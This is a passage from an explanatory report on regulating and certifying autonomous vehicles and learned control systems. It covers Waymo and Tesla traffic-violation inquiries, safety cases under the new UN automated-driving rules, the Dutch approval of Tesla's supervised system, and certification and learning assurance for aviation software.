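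In this case, the car stopped as the law requires and sent an appropriate question to a human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. An engineer who looked only at the car's path would see the same violation as in the autumn. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, including why the assistant gave that answer.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

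Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the problem recurred, but the fix may still have reduced how often it happened, because the period after it was much longer than the two months before it. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following ten, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three. Waymo's figure also has weaknesses. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and decides to issue one, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. The inquiry is still open, and NHTSA has not yet made a finding.

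A separate recall in 2026 covers 3,871 Waymo units whose software, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix to detect and avoid such zones. The recall notice does not show whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected the cones and barriers without treating them as a closure.

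### Tesla's system and traffic law

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas, titled *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The inquiry covers rules on stopping at red lights, keeping out of opposing lanes, and using turn lanes correctly. Six reports describe a car that entered an intersection against a red light and crashed, in at least some cases after coming to a complete stop.

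A car that stops at a red light and then moves off has probably detected something that called for a stop. It may have misread a later change in the signal, looked at the light for another lane, or followed the car beside it, but NHTSA has not said which. A complaint that the display showed the wrong colour would suggest a perception error, though some complaints are about missing warnings instead. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had time to react.

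By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for records that could distinguish between the possible causes. For each crash, Tesla must state how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, whether the system's perception conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the system correctly recorded a red light and still planned to go, the fault lay in a step after perception. Even then, a learned planner's records might not show which rule it was following.

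Finding the violations was laborious. A company can search its data for every airbag that deployed, but a car does not flag a traffic violation that its software fails to recognise. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and on 12 January 2026 staff still had 8,313 records to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to analyse ten confirmed incidents a week.

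Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but does not say how. If the fix was specific to that intersection, the same error could remain at others with a similar layout. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla released a general update to the system in the week the inquiry became public, but this does not establish that the update addressed these violations.

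It is uncertain whether the violations have recurred. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver's account of a Tesla on newer software that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The inquiry covers railway crossings, but this is one driver's account, and the failure may have a different cause from the red-light cases. The inquiry was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

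No one can turn the 58 initial reports into a reliable rate, even though NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with the system engaged, because complaints reach the agency only when drivers decide to make them. Tesla's own safety statistics are also in dispute. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind the statistics weak and misleading.

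NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a separate petition, from September 2026, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The petition includes three links to video footage as support. On 9 October, the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant it. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or when lights flash, so a car can read the number on the sign correctly and still apply the wrong limit. The allegation is unproven, and if the taxis do speed, the cause is unknown.

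### Interference with emergency services

In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged companies to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. The department said a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

This warning involves several rules. Drivers must give way to an approaching ambulance, obey an officer directing traffic, and keep out of a street that firefighters have closed. The last two rules are good candidates for inference because they often depend on a gesture, a parked fire engine or a length of tape instead of a permanent sign.

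But interference can have other causes. A car may not detect a siren, or may detect the ambulance but have nowhere to go. Its cautious default may also cause the interference by stopping the car when its system is uncertain. An investigator cannot tell these causes apart without records of what each car detected and planned.

San Francisco's transportation agency said it is difficult to document incidents in which vehicles drive around officers closing a lane, and California's new reports would miss many of them. There is no reliable count of these incidents. The department asked developers for fixes, but it will be hard to judge whether the fixes work without counts from before and after.

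### When a safe fleet keeps breaking a rule

Waymo's low crash rate and its school-bus violations are both well documented. They are consistent with each other because the crash comparison includes only collisions, and none of the 12 cited violations involved one.

Even if some of these violations had caused injuries, the crash rate would barely have changed. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, the fleet drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks of citations and received one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one violation in 1,000 injured somebody, violations would add one injury crash per 1.2 billion miles. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 800 other injury crashes at its published rate.

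A count of violations does not by itself prove that a fleet is dangerous. For a rule about school buses, the useful rate is violations per stopped bus, but nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. If they met one every 10,000 miles, they would have met 1,400 over the 14 million miles, and 12 violations would be about one in 120. If they met one every 1,000 miles, the rate would be about one in 1,200.

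Human drivers break this rule too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses. A regulator who wants fewer injuries could reasonably accept a fleet that breaks the rule less often than people do.

However, a fleet's errors are more concentrated than those of human drivers, because thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. A bus stop on a common taxi route could therefore be dangerous every morning, even if the average for the city is low. The repeated red-light incidents at Joppa suggest that errors can cluster in one place. An advantage of shared software is that Waymo could update every affected car within two weeks, which is impossible with human drivers.

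An authority deciding whether a fleet reduces harm overall should give most weight to crash rates. Crash rates cannot show that the vehicles comply with traffic law, which the planned UN rules also require for approval. To assess compliance, the authority needs the number of violations per encounter for each important rule.

### Mileage from earlier software

The school-bus case also shows how an update can weaken evidence from earlier driving. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If they had never driven on too early at a school bus in those miles, the zero-failure formula would have supported an upper limit of one such event per 33 million miles. After the August release, the fleet received a citation every 1.2 million miles, a rate nearly 30 times that limit.

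The earlier record may also include such incidents, since NHTSA judged in October 2025 that similar ones had probably occurred before the one in Atlanta. But Waymo states that this behaviour appeared only with the new release, although the feature that avoids holding up buses was already present. A change to one component had unintentionally altered the effect of another.

The formula assumes a constant *λ*, but a software update can change it. The strictest response is to restart the mileage count from zero after each release. At two million miles a week, a fleet would need more than two and a half years on a single version to reach RAND's distance. If the company released new software every eight weeks, it would replace each version long before then, after only 16 million miles, which would support an upper limit on *λ* of one failure per 5.3 million miles.

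Discarding all the earlier mileage is usually too strict, since many updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A company can keep some of it by running old recordings through the new software and comparing the software's plans with what the cars did. Replaying earlier stops for school buses would probably have exposed the August fault, because the new software would have planned to move off while the recorded car stayed still. This method covers only situations that the company thinks to replay and has enough recordings of. An end-to-end model requires replaying more situations, because retraining can change any part of its behaviour.

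Waymo's 271.3 million miles also span many software versions. They are good evidence that the company has managed its fleet and its updates in a way that kept injuries low. They are weaker evidence about the safety of the version now on the road, and very little evidence about a rule that matters once in thousands of miles. To calculate a rate for each version, an authority needs both incidents and miles sorted by version. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version at each incident and the miles driven each month, which would allow a rough estimate of each version's rate.

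An update that repairs a fault needs new evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the school-bus fix had cut citations to a tenth of their former rate, or one per 12 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have to drive 36 million miles without a citation. At two million miles a week, that would take 18 weeks, all in term time, because the vehicles encounter hardly any school buses in summer.

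## Safety cases and approval decisions for road vehicles

Hazard lists, scenario tests and mileage each support a different claim about a vehicle. Before an authority can approve the vehicle, somebody has to combine these claims and explain why they are enough. Under the new UN rules, the manufacturer does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

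### A safety case for the roadworks

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car waits unless someone with authority waves it on". Evidence can be a test result, an analysis or a record of past driving, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A good case also includes counter-arguments, or reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound.

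Suppose the manufacturer of the car at the roadworks claims that wrong responses to workers who override a red light cause at most one hazard per 10 million km. It limits the claim to one city, one software version and one edition of the driving code. Using the rates assumed in the earlier risk calculation for how often the car meets such workers and how often an error is dangerous, the case might look like this:

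| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets at most one such worker per 5,000 km | Fleet records | The records omit workers the cars failed to detect |
| It responds wrongly to at most 1 in 100 of them | No errors in 300 randomly chosen recordings | All the recordings date from summer |
| At most 1 in 20 wrong responses creates a hazard | Staged errors in simulation and on a test track | The track has no trams |

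The argument multiplies the three rates:

1/5,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/10,000,000

A more serious counter-argument is that the safety case covers only workers with authority. Suppose the car also meets a courtesy wave at a red light once per 500 km and wrongly obeys one in 100. If the same share of these errors is dangerous, courtesy waves cause one hazard per million km, ten times the risk in the original claim. The manufacturer then has to collect evidence about courtesy waves or change the car, for example by making it wait for a remote operator.

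A reader can find this gap because the manufacturer states in the safety case what each number refers to. The gap would be harder to find in a list of passed tests. But a manufacturer using this format can still overlook courtesy waves, and a safety case that omits them can look complete.

The standard UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is meant to reduce such omissions. It applies to vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. It lists many subjects that a safety case has to address and calls for an assessment by people independent of the developers, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. It also requires indicators that show, after release, whether the assumptions in the case still hold. Conformity is therefore evidence that the manufacturer considered the listed subjects and argued its case properly,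 but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for two texts on automated driving systems with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and will bind those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech describes GTRs as non-binding templates, with each country deciding whether and how to adopt them.

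Countries can still object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027, and some are already planning additions. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China has said that its national regulation will build on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions.

Both texts differ from the usual vehicle standard. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. According to Sidley, the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the GTR.

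This approach suits a system that infers its rules, because an authority can assess it without a complete written specification of its behaviour. However, two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Since countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could benefit from applying to the most lenient authority.

### The competent and careful driver

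An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed explanation in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this standard as a general concept rather than a particular test. Manufacturers choose how to apply it and explain their choice, including how they allow for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, describe the behaviour expected of it, or combine several approaches. The proposal does not favour any one approach.

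The choice of benchmark can change how often a car is allowed to make a mistake. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 human drivers pass a red light when someone without authority waves them on. A benchmark based on all drivers would allow the car to make this mistake 10% of the time. If the manufacturer removed drunk, distracted and speeding drivers from the data, the figure might fall to 4%. If the manufacturer instead based the benchmark on what a careful driver should do, the car would probably never be allowed to make this mistake.

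The guidance asks manufacturers to select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately, so an authority could reject the 10% benchmark, but only if it noticed that the manufacturer was using it for this rule. A manufacturer that compared only total crash rates could satisfy the general standard without setting any benchmark for obeying road workers.

### Assessing the duty to obey traffic law

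Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law-firm summary, lists the duty to comply with traffic rules alongside avoiding collisions and responding to normal, critical and failure situations. A car that meets the crash-rate standard but keeps passing stopped school buses should therefore still have difficulty gaining approval.

If the duty to obey traffic rules were read literally, almost any car would fail, since even a good driver sometimes crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Under a looser reading, somebody has to decide which violations are acceptable and how often. If the manufacturer decides this in its safety case, the authority needs to see what rate of violations the manufacturer has accepted for each important rule.

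In September 2026, the United Kingdom told the UN working group that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom asked in its paper whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. In November, the forum also had a guidance document before it that was intended to make authorities apply the rules more consistently.

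### Management audits and in-service monitoring

The manufacturer's safety management system covers how the company develops, produces, releases and monitors the vehicle. Sidley reports that the draft GTR requires periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. In the roadworks example, an auditor could ask who learns that a city has changed its traffic law, who decides the correct response in a staged scene, and who can stop a software release.

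Such an audit can provide evidence about later versions as well as the one road-tested, because a sound release process should reduce errors in future releases too. But a company with good procedures can still miss a fault. Waymo has a safety board, yet its August 2025 release made some cars drive on too early at school buses.

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which predate Regulation No. 185, also require a safety management system and in-use reports, according to the European Commission.

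Vehicles covered by the UN rules must also carry a system that records safety-related data. Sidley says the manufacturer must supply this data in standard formats and explain how to interpret it. If a car inferred a rule wrongly, the data could show that the car detected a worker and moved off. It might not show whether the car took the worker's wave as permission, particularly if the model generates a written reason only when needed, as Alpamayo 2 Edge does.

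### The UN's work on artificial intelligence

In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider provisions for end-to-end systems. Japan acknowledged that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but raised concerns about limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour. Under the proposal, the group would first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements specific to these systems, and finally consider amendments. Regulation No. 185 will therefore probably take effect before the group decides whether such systems need special rules.

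A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the April draft, which covers perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end driving. The draft identifies risks in specification, model design and training, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring in use, and notes that regulators may need to evaluate whether current provisions adequately cover how AI is tested and updated. UNECE also reports that the forum extended the group's mandate by a year so it could submit a formal document in June 2027. A reference document can guide authorities but does not itself add requirements to Regulation No. 185.

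The Netherlands proposed a different approach to the same group in October. Authorities would check that a manufacturer has an AI management system governing data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. This system would complement the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to the Dutch presentation, regulators would then not need AI test procedures for each product, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update.

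The second advantage would matter to a company that retrains its model every few weeks, since an authority could hardly repeat a full assessment each time. But retraining can have unintended effects, so the manufacturer's own tests would then have to catch any change in how the car responds to a road worker. An authority could reduce the risk of a missed change by running its own hidden scenarios on a random selection of updates.

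### Learning after approval

The clearest UN statement on learning after approval predates Regulation No. 185. In September 2022, the working party on automated vehicles discussed learning in service, also called online learning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the car industry supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, sets out the procedure.

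On this view, a car that changed its own parameters on the road would need approval for each change that affected its approved functions. This makes learning in service impractical, though it does not explicitly ban it. The industry did not object to freezing models. CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), from the associations of suppliers and carmakers, argued that existing UN rules remained effective for machine learning as vehicles then used it. An expert from another UN agency praised the paper for describing a sequence in which models are tested, frozen and then deployed.

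The rules are less clear for a frozen model that consults a text, such as LLaDA. Regulation No. 156 defines software as digital data and instructions that form part of an electronic control system, so a new handbook stored in the car probably counts as a software change. If the car instead retrieves the handbook from a server that the city maintains, the city could change how the car drives without the manufacturer releasing any software. An approval authority would need to decide beforehand whether such changes require its consent. It could perhaps approve the source of the text and the tests that follow each new edition.

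### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. This is the most prominent recent European decision on a system that handles city traffic, but RDW did not approve it as an automated driving system. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over at once.

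The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval was granted under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, and involved more than 400 requirements. The regulation did not fully cover some of the system's functions. For new technologies that do not fit existing rules, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation lets a national authority grant a provisional approval, valid at first only in its own country. Other member states can accept that approval for their own roads while the EU decides whether to authorise it across the EU. The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026) calls the Tesla decision a provisional EU type approval.

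An exemption of this kind requires supporting evidence. In its guidelines for automated vehicles, the European Commission asks for an explanation of why the technology is incompatible with existing requirements and a description of the safety considerations, the measures taken and the tests. This evidence resembles a short safety case, although the safety case in Regulation No. 185 is broader.

RDW examined the Tesla system for more than 18 months. It says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and that testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. The conditions included busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with the system. Covering that distance in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h, so most of it must have come from driving outside these tests.

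RDW checked how Tesla collected the data and whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its own experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics. Test vehicles with the system were compared with recent Teslas without it. If trained test drivers supervised the first group and ordinary owners drove the second, the drivers could account for part of any difference. RDW does not describe how it allowed for this.

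There is also little data on rare situations. At the rate assumed earlier, the cars would have met only 360 workers overriding a red light. Even if the cars made no errors in those encounters, the data would support an upper limit of about one error per 120 encounters, and no lower.

In its first public explanation, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. In June, RDW said the system was at least as safe as the others, for the same reason. Neither explanation includes a crash rate that would let an outsider check the comparison.

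After approval, RDW required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. It can investigate further or impose measures on the company if the reports justify it. More frequent reports help an authority react sooner to an increase in crashes, but their usefulness for checking inferred rules depends on whether they include violations that harmed nobody.

### What RDW certified

Much of the safety argument in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) depends on the driver. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it initiates, but it assists with driver-initiated manoeuvres without ensuring that they are lawful. According to the introduction, full compliance may be impossible because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

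The wording of the traffic-rule duty also affects how an authority checks it. The regulation uses "shall be designed to" where performance is hard to verify directly and assessors can more easily examine the design, for example by analysing the system's control strategies. If the rules are hand-written, an assessor can look for the rule about red lights and the exception for road workers. An end-to-end model may have no readable control strategy for traffic rules, so an assessor using this method would have little to examine.

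| | Regulation No. 171 | Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Assists a driver | Performs the whole driving task while active |
| Traffic rules | Designed to follow them when the system initiates a manoeuvre | Must comply with them |
| If the system misses a rule | The driver is expected to compensate | The system has no supervising driver to compensate |
| Main evidence | Documents, physical tests and monitoring | Safety case, management audit, tests and monitoring |

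RDW therefore certified that the system meets the requirements for driver assistance under the supervision of an attentive driver. The approval does not establish that the system can infer traffic rules correctly on its own. If the car at the roadworks starts to pass the red light in response to a courtesy wave, the driver is expected to brake under Regulation No. 171.

That can work if the driver notices the mistake in time and knows the local rule. But the regulation itself warns that drivers may supervise less as systems improve, and that driver monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered. Suppose, for illustration, that a system misjudges one traffic rule in 100 and its driver catches 95% of the mistakes. The car then breaks a rule in one of every 2,000 encounters. If the system improves tenfold, to one mistake in 1,000, but the driver becomes complacent and catches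 only 40%, the car breaks a rule slightly more often, in about one of every 1,700 encounters.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a member of Congress asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. RDW says the American and European versions of FSD Supervised are not comparable, so the American recordings of sleeping drivers are not direct evidence about the system RDW approved. They do show why an authority needs evidence about driver supervision from months of ordinary use as well as from tests.

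The approval may also go beyond the rules planned for Regulation No. 171. The original 2024 text leaves the section on system-initiated manoeuvres blank. In January 2026, a UN working party discussed wider rules, which the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, criticised in its *Briefing*. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC told RDW that the Tesla system's functions appeared to exceed even the planned amendments.

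### Decisions in the rest of Europe

*EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (electrive, 2026) reports that a committee of EU member states discussed the system on 5 May without an expected vote and scheduled a second discussion for 30 June. Meanwhile, individual countries accepted the Dutch approval. *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) lists authorisations in Lithuania and Estonia by early June, a test programme in Flanders and a planned law in Greece.

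By October, The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) counted seven countries besides the Netherlands, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, while Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* counts seven EU countries in all. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU and that Tesla offered to rename the system.

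Much of the disagreement concerned speed limits, because the system let drivers choose settings that took the car above them. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official had concerns about this but said Estonia approved the system because drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority also said that drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits. Finland and Norway raised concerns, and Sweden indicated that it might oppose EU approval.

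The original Regulation No. 171 prohibits a setting that lets the driver exceed the detected limit by a default amount. RDW does not say in its public explanations how Tesla's speed settings fit with that provision, or whether the exemption or a later amendment permitted them. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved changes, requested by Tesla, that reduced the maximum margin above the limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the highest permitted speed fell from 75 to 55 km/h. Critics could see this margin and object to it because it was written as a number, and Tesla could change it without retraining a model. A learned tendency to obey courtesy waves would be harder to find and correct.

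EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date for the vote and Tesla Assisted Driving as the system's new name. If the states refuse, Article 39 requires RDW to revoke the provisional approval after six months.

ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that a vote in favour would require the Commission, under Article 40, to propose changes to Regulation No. 171. An exemption for one manufacturer's product could therefore lead to general rules for all such systems, although the committee meets in private and gives outside groups no formal chance to question the evidence.

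### American, Californian and British approval

American manufacturers self-certify to federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley notes that the GTR, with its flexible safety case, does not take that form, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal regulations. A country that finds it cannot adopt a GTR is expected to give the UN forum written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

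NHTSA has considered voluntary alternatives. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a proposed programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. From July 2026 to July 2027, the agency is collecting comments on its planned voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and management systems.

NHTSA also plans a rulemaking (RIN 2127-AM99) on behavioural tests, which could extend self-certification to driving behaviour. To be objective, a test of the roadworks scenario would probably need the same dummy, flag and arm movement every time, so that any laboratory could repeat it. But a manufacturer could then train its model for that particular dummy, so NHTSA would also need some hidden variations.

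California adds state permits to the federal system. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy vehicles to the public, so the state can review a company's testing at one stage before allowing the next. The state's 2018 rules required manufacturers applying for a deployment permit to certify that their vehicles were designed to comply with California's traffic code. This is still self-certification, but the Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse or suspend a permit.

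The DMV used this power in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. One of Cruise's driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Suspending permits can stop a fleet quickly, but in this case the DMV acted only after a serious injury.

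Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to type approval. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines, for legality, as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This avoids the difficulty of requiring perfect compliance and suits a learned model whose errors engineers can only estimate. But the Act does not give a number, so somebody has to decide what "acceptably low" means for each kind of infraction.

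Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to the UN's. The Act also lets inspectors investigate incidents and makes it an offence, in some circumstances, to give false safety information or withhold important information. In June 2025, the government said it planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

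### When the manufacturer writes its own case

Nearly all of these systems are open to the objection that the manufacturer, which wants approval, chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and knows which results are unfavourable. An authority that reads a persuasive 500-page case may check only the claims in it and fail to look for risks the manufacturer left out.

The dispute over Tesla's evidence shows that the concern is realistic. ETSC cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. According to The News International, a later Reuters investigation found the evidence thinner than Tesla claimed. In a letter to ministers, ETSC argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. RDW replies that it verified Tesla's data and ran its own tests. But RDW also says that commercial confidentiality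 limits what it can publish, and Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well RDW's checks answer the criticism.

Defenders of safety cases can argue that independent audits and monitoring after approval correct for the manufacturer's bias. This argument is convincing when an auditor can check a claim against evidence outside the case, for example by repeating a braking test, recalculating a crash rate or confirming that the car's software matches the approved version. Manufacturers also know more about their systems than an authority could learn in a year, so a case written entirely by the authority would probably be worse.

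The reply is weaker when a model has inferred the rules. The manufacturer may have no record of a wrong rule to conceal, because neither its engineers nor its software noticed the mistake. An honest auditor who checks every document will then find nothing missing. Monitoring may not help either, because Regulation No. 171 defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone seriously enough to need medical assistance, or that sets off an airbag or similar device. Driving unlawfully through an empty junction does not meet that definition, though an authority can ask for other data.

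Investigators could find some of these errors after a crash, but ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The article also cites a Dutch driver who reported that the system crossed a solid white line. One report doesn't show how often this happens, and without an independent investigation, nobody outside Tesla and RDW can determine whether the system failed to detect the line or inferred that crossing it was allowed.

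Dividing the work between companies could create another gap. Carmakers may buy a driving model from a supplier, and the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether authorities could approve such a system separately from the car. They say this could avoid repeated assessments for different vehicles, but warn that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. A carmaker could then sign a safety case without having seen its most important evidence.

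An authority could reduce these problems by asking someone else to write the counter-arguments. The road workers and traffic police who suggest test scenarios could also list ways the car might misjudge a signal, and the manufacturer would have to answer them with evidence. Publishing the claims, objections and answers would let a road worker who uses a paddle check whether anyone had tested the car with one, while revealing little about how the model works.

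## Certification of drones and aircraft

Car regulators accept safety cases partly because nobody can write a complete specification for driving. Aviation authorities have long expected a complete specification for aircraft software, with a written reason for every line of code. Any learned system, including one that infers its own operating rules, is therefore harder to certify for aircraft than for cars.

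### Failure probabilities and lines of code

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. For large passenger aircraft, the worst effect determines how rare the failure must be and sets the design assurance level, which determines how strictly the developer must write and check the software. The software standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text under the name ED-12C.

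| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Design assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 |

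The probabilities apply to a failure whatever its cause. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software, and flight testing could not establish one at the top level. Demonstrating a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the zero-failure formula used earlier for road mileage. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. Authorities therefore rely on evidence about how the developer produced the code.

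Much of this evidence consists of traces. Engineers divide each requirement into more detailed ones until they can write code from them, and record the links in both directions. They must remove or justify code that no requirement calls for. A reviewer can trace the requirement "warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 ft and the landing gear is up" to one conditional statement. At level A, tests must also show that each condition independently affects the result. This example needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false, a different one each time.

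A trained neural network can pass these checks without satisfying their purpose. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a reviewer can trace it to a requirement to do that arithmetic, and processing a single image may run every line. But the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and a reviewer cannot use the requirements to explain why one parameter is 0.37 instead of 0.41. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges this gap, finding no assurance requirements for data-driven learning in existing practice.

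### Learning assurance

The proposed substitute is learning assurance, which shifts much of the tracing from the code to the data. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, learning assurance came from a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up.

For a drone that picks an emergency landing site from camera images, the developer first states the required performance and the operating conditions, such as height, light and types of ground. The developer then derives data requirements from these, for instance that a certain share of images must show fields at dusk with people in them. The images are then divided into one set for training, one for choosing between versions of the model, and one for the final test.

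During training, the developer records the model's structure, settings and software versions so that another team can repeat the training. After the final test, engineers convert the model to run on the drone's computer and test it again, because conversion can change its outputs. An auditor can then trace a requirement about dusk to the images of dusk and to the test results on those images, but not to a particular parameter in the model.

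The developer also has to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new images as on the test images. A standard statistical bound gives a margin for this:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of test images and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the model picks a bad site in 1% of 10,000 images and *δ* is 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 2.2%. With no errors, the zero-failure formula gives a limit of about one in 3,300. Both limits are far above the probabilities allowed for hazardous failures, so engineers usually need a second safeguard, such as a run-time monitor.

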